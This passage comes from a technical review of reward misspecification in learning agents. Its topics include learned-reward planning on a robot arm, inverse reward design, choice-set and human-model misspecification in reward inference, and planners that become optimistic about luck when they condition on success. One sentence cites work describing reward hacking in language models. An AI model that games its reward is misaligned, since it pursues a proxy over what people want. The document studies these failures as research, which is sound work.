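In the four-plan example, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so σ is 1.73. At temperature 0.5, s is 1.43 and the estimated gain is 1.34. The guarantee is 1.34 − 1.73 × 1.43 = −1.13, and the true change is −1.11.

If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the learned rewards, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, so the planner should keep equal weights. In the example, the learned rewards have a standard deviation of 1.12 and σ is 1.73, so the arm should weight its plans equally. Preferences don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards can be rescaled. After the best rescaling, the threshold becomes a correlation of zero between learned and true rewards across the plans.

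Below the threshold, the best guarantee comes from the linear weights of a chi-squared penalty, at the temperature where

T × s = σ

The planner can compute the left-hand side from its own weights and lower the temperature until the two sides match. Suppose plan D's true reward is 2, so the learned reward is too high by 2 instead of 4. Then σ is 0.87 and, with s equal to 1, the rule gives a temperature of 0.87. Plans A to D get 0%, 4.5%, 33.3% and 62.2% of the weight. The guaranteed gain is 0.21 and the true gain is 0.33, whereas choosing D outright would gain nothing.

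If a planner always picks the top plan, the guarantee weakens as it samples more plans. For this planner, s is √(N − 1), but if the scores are normally distributed, the top score's lead over the average grows only like √(2 log N). With 256 plans, the lead is about 3 standard deviations, so the guarantee is positive only if σ is less than about a fifth of the learned reward's spread.

The planner cannot compute σ on its own. Disagreement within an ensemble of five learned rewards underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five were trained on the same labels. Bakshi and Bose instead have a person choose the better plan in each of 100 pairs sampled by the planner. If the learned reward ranks the plans the same way in a share c of the pairs, the estimated correlation is sin(π(c − ½)). At 50% agreement the correlation is zero, and the planner does not search. At 75% it is 0.71, which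 sets σ to 0.71 times the learned reward's spread.

When those 100 rankings came from the true returns, the arm succeeded in every run. The average return was 840 on the drawer with simulated labels and 959 on the plate, and with human labels the rule switched the search off. This was the safest fix tested, but running the cloned policy alone still scored higher on all three. A mistake that the labeller shares with the learned reward does not show up as disagreement. When the person whose labels had trained the reward also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other researcher ranked them.

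### Extremal and regressional failures

Bakshi and Bose distinguish two kinds of failure by the learned reward of the episode the robot carried out. On the drawer with simulated labels, this reward rose under harder search while the true return fell. The arm had lifted its hand into a part of the workspace missing from the data, which matches Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of extremal Goodhart. On the plate, and with human labels, the learned reward of the executed episode also fell. Plans looked good when the planner chose them but worse once it replanned, which Bakshi and Bose interpret as the optimizer's curse, or regressional Goodhart.

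Results from a pessimistic ensemble fit this division. Subtracting the disagreement among five learned rewards from their average raised the hard-search return on the drawer from 504 to 801 with simulated labels, because the rewards disagreed about unfamiliar states. With human labels, it raised the return only from 216 to 261.

Bakshi and Bose present the two patterns as their interpretation, not as proven mechanisms. The regressional label fits the plate task better than the human-labelled drawer task. Selecting on scores with independent, normally distributed noise should still help a little on average. It did on the plate task, where the loss came from consequences beyond the 20-step horizon. On the human-labelled drawer task, choosing among plans itself lost 373 points per episode. The arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it, which could also be a causal failure, since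 pulling coincides with the drawer opening only when the hand is holding the handle. Bakshi and Bose's test would not distinguish a regressional failure from a causal one. Adversarial failure does not apply because no other agent was involved.

### The planner and the reward

In inference terms, the defect is in the likelihood, exp(learned reward / T), and MPPI has no step that corrects it. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that MPPI is a form of gradient-based optimisation with a KL penalty. The prior limits how far each step departs from the cloned policy, but small departures add up because every cycle starts from the state the last one produced. In nearly all the settings where hard search did damage, the learned reward ranked plans less accurately in the states the search reached than in those the cloned policy visits.

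The cross-entropy method, which refits its samples to the highest-scoring plans instead of using exponential weights, did no better. It never succeeded on the plate when it used an optimistic version of the learned reward, and it still failed without the optimism. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same learned models and found that all of them overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount. Describing MPPI as inference therefore restates the failure in other terms. A higher temperature reduces the damage, as weaker optimisation would for a maximiser.

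Whether search helps depends on the learned reward, as the window task and the drawer task with 2,000 labels show. It also depends on where the labels come from. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on recordings of the planner's own behaviour, much as envelope sampling does for language models. Hard search on the drawer task then scored 834 instead of 504. With the pessimistic ensemble it scored 975, more than the cloned policy and about as much as with 2,000 ordinary labels.

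## Treating a written reward as evidence about what is wanted

The arm that failed to open the drawer treated its learned reward as exactly what people wanted. A robot could instead treat a reward as evidence about what people want and allow for other possibilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to rewards that a designer writes by hand.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that covers targets, dirt and grass, and it works well wherever she tests it. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never thought about. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximises it may drive straight through. This is extremal Goodhart, because the reward matched Alice's goal only on familiar terrain.

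### Working back from the reward to the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environments she has in mind. Suppose that every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Write w for the true weights, u for the weights Alice wrote, and f(u) for the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows u in the training environment. The likelihood is

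P(u | w) = exp(β × w·f(u)) / Z(w)

where w·f(u) is the true value of that behaviour and β sets how good the robot takes Alice to be at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true rewards:

P(w | u) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·f(u)) / Z(w)

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count in f(u) is zero for every reward Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, so the robot correctly learns nothing about lava even though it learns a lot about dirt and grass.

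Z(w) is hard to compute, because each reward in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling a limited number of rewards or treating Alice's reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

### Why the robot also has to be cautious

Uncertainty about lava does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes 4 steps, one of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes 8. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10.

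| | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior takes the direct route, as it would under Alice's original reward. The reward is linear in the weights, so this is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average lava weight is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample rewards from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

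Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule makes choices that depend on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. If one of two actions always scores zero, the rule picks it unless the other action is better under every sampled reward. The robot therefore needs a reference point, such as the value of staying where it is. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists similar options, including taking the worst case separately for each state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this much more robust than taking the worst case over the whole path. They suggest that this is because, for each dangerous terrain, the per-state version needs only one sampled reward that penalises it, while the whole-path version needs a single sample that penalises all of them.

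They tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a lava detector that Alice's reward did not use. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both versions, whereas a robot that followed the written reward often did not.

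The harder versions had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers, the results were nearly as good. When her reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

In the simple versions, inference with worst-case planning removes the failure, as long as the prior includes rewards that penalise lava. But the cautious robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar cell in the table were a pot of gold worth +10, the robot would score 14 points less by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot to need to ask the designer follow-up questions. They also acknowledged that their model of the designer's mistakes was simple and left out systematic bias.

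Dragan, one of the paper's authors, returned to the lava example in a FAR AI talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She argues that keeping a full distribution over rewards deals with spurious correlations in the feedback, but that systematically biased feedback will still lead to very wrong conclusions.

### A person who never considered the best option

To compute Z(w), the robot must know which rewards Alice could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes this set is known. A robot that learns from other kinds of behaviour must also know which options the person could have chosen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons and the use of an off switch as noisy choices from a known set of options.

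*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

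Such an error grows quickly. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between A and B without knowing that option C exists, while the robot assumes that they considered all three. The robot has two hypotheses about the options' values, and expects the person to choose each option with probability proportional to exp(value).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value under H1 (true) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value under H2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
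| Choices the robot expects under H1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Choices the robot expects under H2 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Person's actual choices | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0% |

Whether the person picks A or B, the robot considers that choice 2.35 times as probable under H2 as under H1. Ten choices therefore multiply the odds of H2, the wrong hypothesis, by more than 5,000. They should have left the odds unchanged, because A and B have the same values under both hypotheses.

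If the robot began with a 60% belief in H1, it would expect C to be worth 1.2 and would correctly choose it over B for the person. After the robot sees a single choice, its belief in H1 falls to 39% and C's expected value falls to 0.78, so it switches to B. Inference makes the failure worse here, since a robot that ignored the choices and maximised expected value under its prior would have picked C. Worst-case planning would not help, because C could be worth 0 and B is always worth 1.

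The robot could notice that something is wrong by checking how well each hypothesis predicts the person's choices on its own. Both fit badly: even under H2, the person should choose C about a fifth of the time, so fifty choices in a row without C would happen only about once in 150,000 attempts. Comparing the two hypotheses with Bayes' rule would not reveal this, because the rule measures them only against each other.

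### Where a wrong model settles

More data of the same kind would not correct the robot. Berk showed in 1966 that if the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses allowed by the prior that have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk as the first to study how a posterior behaves in the long run when the model is wrong.

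*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an informal argument for the theorem. Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses, on average by the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. In the example, H2 is 0.24 nats from the person's actual choices and H1 is 1.09 nats away. The log odds therefore move toward H2 by an average of about 0.86 nats per observation, which corresponds to a factor of 2.35 in the odds. The posterior settles on H2, even though H1 has the right values.

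The hypothesis that best predicts the observations can still lead to bad decisions, as it did with the flooded cars. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise describes reward hacking in language models as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model.

With only two hypotheses, the theorem follows almost directly from the calculation above. For richer models, *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the theorem can fail even when the prior gives weight to distributions near the closest one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version under stronger conditions and bounds how fast the posterior concentrates.

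The learner's own actions can also affect the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then stays near the hypotheses that best fit the data from the mix of actions taken so far. If that mix keeps changing, the best-fitting hypothesis may change too. Economists use such results to study people who learn with wrong models, and *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls Berk's theorem central to that work.

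A robot can take advantage of this by changing what it observes. If it asked the person to choose between B and C, they would pick C 73% of the time. Each choice of C would multiply the odds for H1 by 2.72, and each choice of B would divide them by 2.72. On average, it would take about 19 such questions to undo the ten misread choices. A robot that recognised those choices as uninformative about C could start from its prior instead. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes this approach with a robot that records which features a person's teaching covered reliably and asks about the others.

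### Errors about options and errors about people

Freedman and colleagues measured how much damage different errors about a person's options cause. In four simulated grid worlds, a simulated person picked the best path from one randomly chosen set, and the robot assumed the person had picked it from a different set. The table gives the average *regret*, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row covers 24 trials.

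| Could the person choose the best path? | Robot's assumed set of paths | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set often made no difference. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two sets turns one kind of error into the other. When the person would pick the same path from either set, a wrong set is as likely to help as to hurt.

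The example with options A, B and C belongs in the fourth row. The fifth row includes one case with a regret of 24.7. The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. For example, someone who has only two long paths through lava picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks shorter and safer paths were available, it concludes that the person likes long walks and lava.

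Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst in the set. That protects against the most harmful errors but makes the error about option C more likely. They also caution that random sets of options are unrealistic. Regret was 0.67 in a separate test where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might.

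People also misjudge the options they do consider. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. When the robot treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its prior. In many cases, it did better than this by assuming the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength.

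A robot can learn more about what a person wants from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour, provided it models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, while drivers who planned less far ahead tried to overtake if they liked speed. With four possible preferences, the robot could learn at most 1.39 nats. It learned 0.70 nats from drivers who looked 3 steps ahead and 0.004 nats from drivers who looked 7 steps ahead.

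All these simulations assume that the person behaves in a fixed way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even work on flawed human behaviour usually assumes this, and instead studies people who are still learning the task.

### Whether a small error can do large damage

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result in favour and one against.

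The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the robot's model in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot observed, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

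The encouraging result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make that action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes even better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence from the person to the model

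where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model of the person then lowers the upper limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the robot's model of the players shifted from near-perfect play towards how they actually played.

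The example with options A, B and C does not contradict this, because a person who never sees C is far from the robot's model. If the person sometimes notices C, the posterior settles on the right hypothesis when they notice it more than about 64% of the time, and on the wrong one when they notice it less often.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which wrong assumptions a robot can make and still be sure of inferring a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. If the robot assumes people always act optimally, it cannot tolerate any error. If it assumes better actions are exponentially more likely, its inference still works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But none of the standard models tolerates a wrong *discount rate*, which sets how much less a later reward counts, or a wrong model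 of how actions affect the world.

The discount rate matters because some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour. Suppose each step from state s to state s′ earns an extra γ × F(s′) − F(s), where γ is the person's discount rate and F is any function of the state. The extras cancel along every path except for a fixed amount at the start, so they do not affect what the person does. If the robot uses a different rate γ′, an amount (γ − γ′) × F(s′) remains at every step. For example, if γ is 0.99 and γ′ is 0.98, entering a state where F is 1,000 earns a false bonus of 10. F can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit even when the two rates are close.

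*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the discount rate or in the model of the world can lead a robot to infer a reward far from the correct one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible behaviour identically. However small the error, the robot cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward.

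They also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, someone who values X at 0.01 more than Y picks X 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. The two behave almost identically, but a robot that optimises for one does the opposite of what the other wants.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring distance between reward parameters, since two rewards with nearly equal parameters can rank behaviour in opposite ways. They also object that the encouraging result relies on two assumptions: that a single reward fits best, which is rarely true, and a further condition that may not hold for real people. But their theorems concern the worst case over all possible rewards, and don't show how often large errors occur. They note that ruling out some rewards in advance could remove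 the problem cases, as long as the true reward is not ruled out too.

In both papers, a wrong temperature is harmless if the rest of the standard noisy model is right, because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to experts who are slightly mistaken about the task. If some reward close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour exactly, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This fits Skalse and Abate's general theorem that the standard noisy models tolerate exactly the errors that amount to a small change in the reward. Overlooking option C is not such an error, because the robot can't distinguish it from an intense dislike of C.

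More data cannot correct a wrong behavioural model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that such a model still leads to a well-defined reward, but this may not be the person's actual reward. The paper's error bounds cover only the error that comes from using limited data to estimate the reward the model implies.

### Optimising a mixture of rewards

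Even a posterior that includes the true reward may be unsafe to optimise. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had argued that properly accounting for uncertainty about rewards defeats Goodhart's law. Demski replied in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* that strongly optimising a weighted average could sacrifice the true reward completely. For example, if the robot gives the true reward a weight of 40% and a wrong one 60%, with both scaled from 0 to 1, it could maximise the average by scoring 1 on the wrong reward and 0 on the true one.

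| | True reward | Wrong reward | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the true reward | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Best plan for the wrong reward | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The robot picks the second plan, which is worthless by the true reward. Demski points out that a weight sets the rate at which the robot trades one reward against another and does not reserve a share of the outcome for each. On a first analysis, the robot is guaranteed to avoid worthless plans only if the true reward has a weight above one half. With a weight of 60%, the best plan for the true reward would score at least 0.60, while a plan worthless by the true reward could score at most 0.40.

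Worst-case planning would choose the compromise, as long as the true reward was among the robot's samples. Demski's argument is about averaging, and a commenter on his post mentions alternatives, such as a "parliament" in which the candidate rewards bargain with each other.

Armstrong replied that Demski's threshold of one half applies only when the true reward is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If people lose a great deal when something they care about runs out, maximising the average reward will protect it. Suppose the two rewards compete for a fixed budget and each is worth the square root of its share. The robot then maximises 0.4 × √x + 0.6 × √(1 − x), where x is the true reward's share of the budget. The best x is 31%, which gives 55% of the true reward's maximum. If both rewards were proportional to their shares, the best x would be zero.

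Diminishing returns help only if the robot's hypotheses include them. If the robot wrongly treats both the true reward and the other one as proportional to their shares, it will still give the true reward nothing. Armstrong accepts that this requires realizability, meaning that the robot's set of hypotheses includes the true one. He proposes defining what people want as the output of a specified procedure for combining their preferences. The right answer is then in the robot's set by definition, provided that the set is large enough. Demski doubts that a robot could use such a large set in practice, or that people have an exact utility function.

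He would rather rely on how the robot learns its hypotheses. Rewards that have to explain the same data tend to agree about a lot, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while completely failing another. He suspects this won't be enough. H1 and H2 agree perfectly about A and B, the only options the person ever chose, but they disagree about C, the option that matters for the robot's decision.

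## Conditioning on success in a game of chance

The robot that misjudged option C had a wrong model of the person it was helping. A planner whose rewards and probabilities are all correct can also choose badly if it conditions on success when outcomes depend partly on chance.

Suppose a gamble pays +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure payment of 1. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the sure payment. A planner that gives the two options equal prior probability and conditions on the optimality variable at temperature 1 gambles 99.9% of the time.

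### How luck enters the value of an action

In Levine's backward calculation, let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on goes well after action a in state s, and let β(s) be its average over the prior's actions in that state. At temperature 1,

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × E[β(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the chance events that determine it. Writing Q and V for the logarithms of β(s, a) and β(s) gives

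Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

If the action always leads to the same state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and Q is the reward plus the value of the next state, as in ordinary planning. When chance plays a part, ordinary planning adds the expected next value, E[V(s′)]. Levine's formula gives far more weight to the best outcomes. For the gamble, the score is

log(0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(−10)) ≈ 10 − log(10) ≈ 7.7

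The loss contributes almost nothing to the score. If it were −1,000 instead of −10, the expected value would fall to −899, but the score would still be 7.7.

The same formula favoured the reading programme with the smaller trial. More trials would have reduced the bonus for uncertainty in that case, but more data would not reduce it here because the planner already knows the exact odds.

Subtracting 10 from every reward makes the exponentials valid probabilities. A win then counts as a success with probability 1, so the gamble succeeds about 10% of the time. The sure payment counts as a success with probability exp(−9), or about 0.01%.

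Conditioning on success also changes the planner's beliefs about the gamble itself. The real probability of losing is 90%, but given success it is about 1 in 54 million. Levine describes this as a planner that assumes it can influence chance events at a cost. The cost is a KL divergence:

log E_p[exp(V)] = the maximum over q of E_q[V] − KL(q‖p)

where p is the real distribution of outcomes and q is any other. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 100% costs log(10), or 2.3 nats, and secures a reward of 10, which leaves 7.7. No real gambler can make that trade.

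The table shows how often the planner gambles at different temperatures. The last column gives the figures for a planner that puts the expected reward in the exponent instead.

| Temperature | Gamble's score | Chance of gambling, conditioning on success | Chance of gambling, using expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.8 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 10 | −5.1 | 35.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 7.7 | 99.9% | 0.01% |
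| 0.1 | 9.8 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The gamble scores higher than the sure payment at any temperature below about 4. Lowering the temperature therefore now leads to choosing the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely, instead of to ordinary maximisation.

### Agents that imitate successful episodes

A *return-conditioned policy* conditions on success without using an exponential. It is a network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the *return*, which is the total reward the episode went on to earn. A user enters the return they want, and the agent takes the predicted action. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

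Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a task with three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, and the recorded agent chose all three equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the episodes with a return of 1, two thirds therefore come from the safe action and one third from this gamble. An agent that copies these proportions has an average return of

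−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

when the user asks for 1. More data would only estimate the proportions more precisely.

Asking an agent for a higher return can lower the return it gets. With the gamble that pays +10 or −10, an agent asked for a return of 1 would always take the sure payment, while an agent asked for 10 would always gamble and average −8.

Paster and colleagues call a goal *consistently achievable* if an agent conditioned on it always reaches it. They prove that a goal from the recorded data has this property exactly when

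P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, learning that an episode reached the goal must not reveal anything about how chance events turned out. A return of 1 fails this test, because a gamble that returned 1 must have been lucky. An earlier version of the theorem used only the latest state and action instead of the whole history. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version also requires a policy with memory.

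The theorem suggests conditioning on something that luck does not affect. The team's method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups. Its training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict the next state, so the groups reflect what the agent did and not how lucky it was. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with the average return of its group and trains the policy on those averages. In the three-action task, episodes can be grouped by action, and only the safe action's group has an average return of 1.

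The team also tested the methods on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that 20% of the time it failed to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. The agent could guarantee a win by playing perfectly, or it could fill that column and rely on the opponent failing to block it. The recorded games included both approaches. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent scored 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method, is the closest to a plain maximiser because it estimates expected values.

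| Task | Return-conditioned | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the return-conditioned agent comes from the paper's text. The results table lists 0.8, but a simpler network scored 0.24, which supports the text's lower figure. In 2048, the return-conditioned agent did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

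On simulated robots, where chance plays almost no part, ESPER and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well. Paster and colleagues note that most benchmarks for these methods are nearly deterministic, which hid the problem. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training is sensitive to settings.

### Keeping success out of the dynamics

Levine corrects the planner by restricting which distributions it may use. Instead of the exact posterior, the planner looks for the closest distribution in which chance events keep their real probabilities and only the policy can change. Minimising the KL divergence under this restriction gives

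Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The gamble now scores −8, and the planner takes it 0.01% of the time at temperature 1. In this form of variational inference, the approximation leads to better decisions than the exact posterior, because the exact posterior includes good luck that no policy can produce.

Tolpin weights complete policies by their expected return, simulating states and actions forward without ever conditioning on them. This method and the optimality variable give similar results when the stakes are small relative to the temperature. If one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another does so with probability 0.1, the optimality variable assigns the better action a probability of 68.5%, and Tolpin's method assigns it 69.0%.

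An estimate of the expected return can still depend on luck, because a simulated episode may happen to go well. Tolpin therefore gives all the candidate policies in a batch the same random draws, so that differences in their weights come from the policies and not the draws.

Levine's and Tolpin's repairs can give different behaviour when an agent returns to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, the first action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the second gives no reward and returns the agent to the start with probability ρ. Under the posterior over policies, the agent chooses the first action 73% of the time, whatever ρ is. Levine's repair also rewards randomness at every visit, which makes returning to the start valuable. When ρ is 0.9, the agent takes the first action on only 22% of visits, but it returns often enough to collect the reward in about 74% of episodes.

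### Four types of inference

According to Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations. These differ in how they treat the agent's later actions:

- *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference finds the single best combination of actions and chance events.
- *Marginal* inference averages over chance events and over all the later actions in the prior.
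- *Marginal MAP* inference averages over chance events and finds the best fixed sequence of actions.
- *Planning* inference averages over chance events and finds the best policy, which can respond to what happens.

Suppose an agent can either take a sure 3.5 or play a game in which it sees a coin land and then names a side, earning 4 if it is right and 0 if wrong. Playing is better because the agent can name the side it saw. The table gives the scores of this game and the original gamble under each type of inference.

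| Type of inference | Gamble | Naming the coin's side |
|---|---|---|
| MAP, temperature 1 | 7.7 | 3.31 |
| Marginal, temperature 1 | 7.7 | 3.33 |
| Marginal MAP, temperature 1 | 7.7 | 3.33 |
| Planning, temperature 1 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Planning, very high temperature | −8 | 4 |
| Sure alternative | 1 | 3.5 |

The coin game scores higher than the sure alternative only under planning inference. Under marginal MAP, the agent has to fix its answer before the coin lands, and under marginal inference, it names a side at random.

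Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that all four types of inference optimise the same expression except for its entropy term, which measures uncertainty. Marginal inference includes the entropy of both states and actions. Planning inference leaves out the entropy of actions given states, so keeping several actions open doesn't raise its score. Without chance events, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same score.

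This change does not remove the preference for risk. For a total reward R, planning inference finds the policy with the highest

T × log E[exp(R/T)]

which approaches the expected reward only as the temperature rises towards infinity. In Levine's original posterior, a high temperature also reduces optimism, but it moves the choice back towards the prior, so the planner still gambles almost half the time at temperature 100. Planning inference always selects the best policy, so the temperature changes only its attitude to risk.

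The team compared the types of inference on 5,000 small random problems. Their approximate planning algorithm chose better actions than exact versions of the other three types when chance played a large part, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when chance played a small part. On six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition, the algorithm's advantage over a leading planner based on marginal MAP was clearest in the two with the most randomness.

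### Corrections in expected free energy planners

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) applies this correction to planners that minimise *expected free energy*, an objective that combines reaching preferred states with gaining information. The paper calls the problem *optimistic inference*. Its correction adds the entropy of actions given states to the objective that the planner minimises, which is equivalent to leaving that entropy out of the entropy term.

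In one test by Nuijten and colleagues, an agent that could see only nearby squares had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 4% of episodes without the correction and 89% with it. But they describe the task as mainly navigation with a limited view, so this gain does not measure how much harm optimism about luck caused.

In the Reactivity Maze, the agent had to visit a cue to learn which goal gave the reward, and then respond to random movements. Without the correction, the agent skipped the cue and took a safe reward of 0.33 every time. Adding only the correction lowered the average reward to 0.18, because the agent still didn't visit the cue. A version that also assigned value to information earned the maximum of 1.

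In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain that marginal inference can commit to favourable states that the policy alone cannot produce. They tested the corrections on three grid-world tasks that require information. The planning correction raised the success rate from 1.2% to 5.5% in one task and made no clear difference in the other two. Adding the information terms raised the success rate in that first task to 40.7%.

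Both papers equate the corrected objective with maximising expected reward. This holds if the planner also keeps the real probabilities of chance events, as in Levine's repair. The correction applies only to actions, so the planner can still change the probabilities it assigns to chance events. In the original gamble at temperature 1, the corrected objective still gives a score of 7.7.

### Whether this is regressional Goodhart

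Regressional Goodhart correctly describes the data. An episode's return is the average return of the agent's behaviour plus luck, so selecting for high returns also selects for luck. ESPER uses averaging, a standard remedy for noise, but the regressional description does not specify what to average over.

In the coin game, suppose the recorded agent named a side at random. Playing then returned 2 on average, less than the sure 3.5. Someone who replaced each return with the average for its opening move would decline to play, even though the agent can avoid the wrong answers that lower the average. The causal description separates the agent's choices from events outside its control. Averaging only over how the coin lands, and keeping the best answer for each side, gives the correct value of 4.

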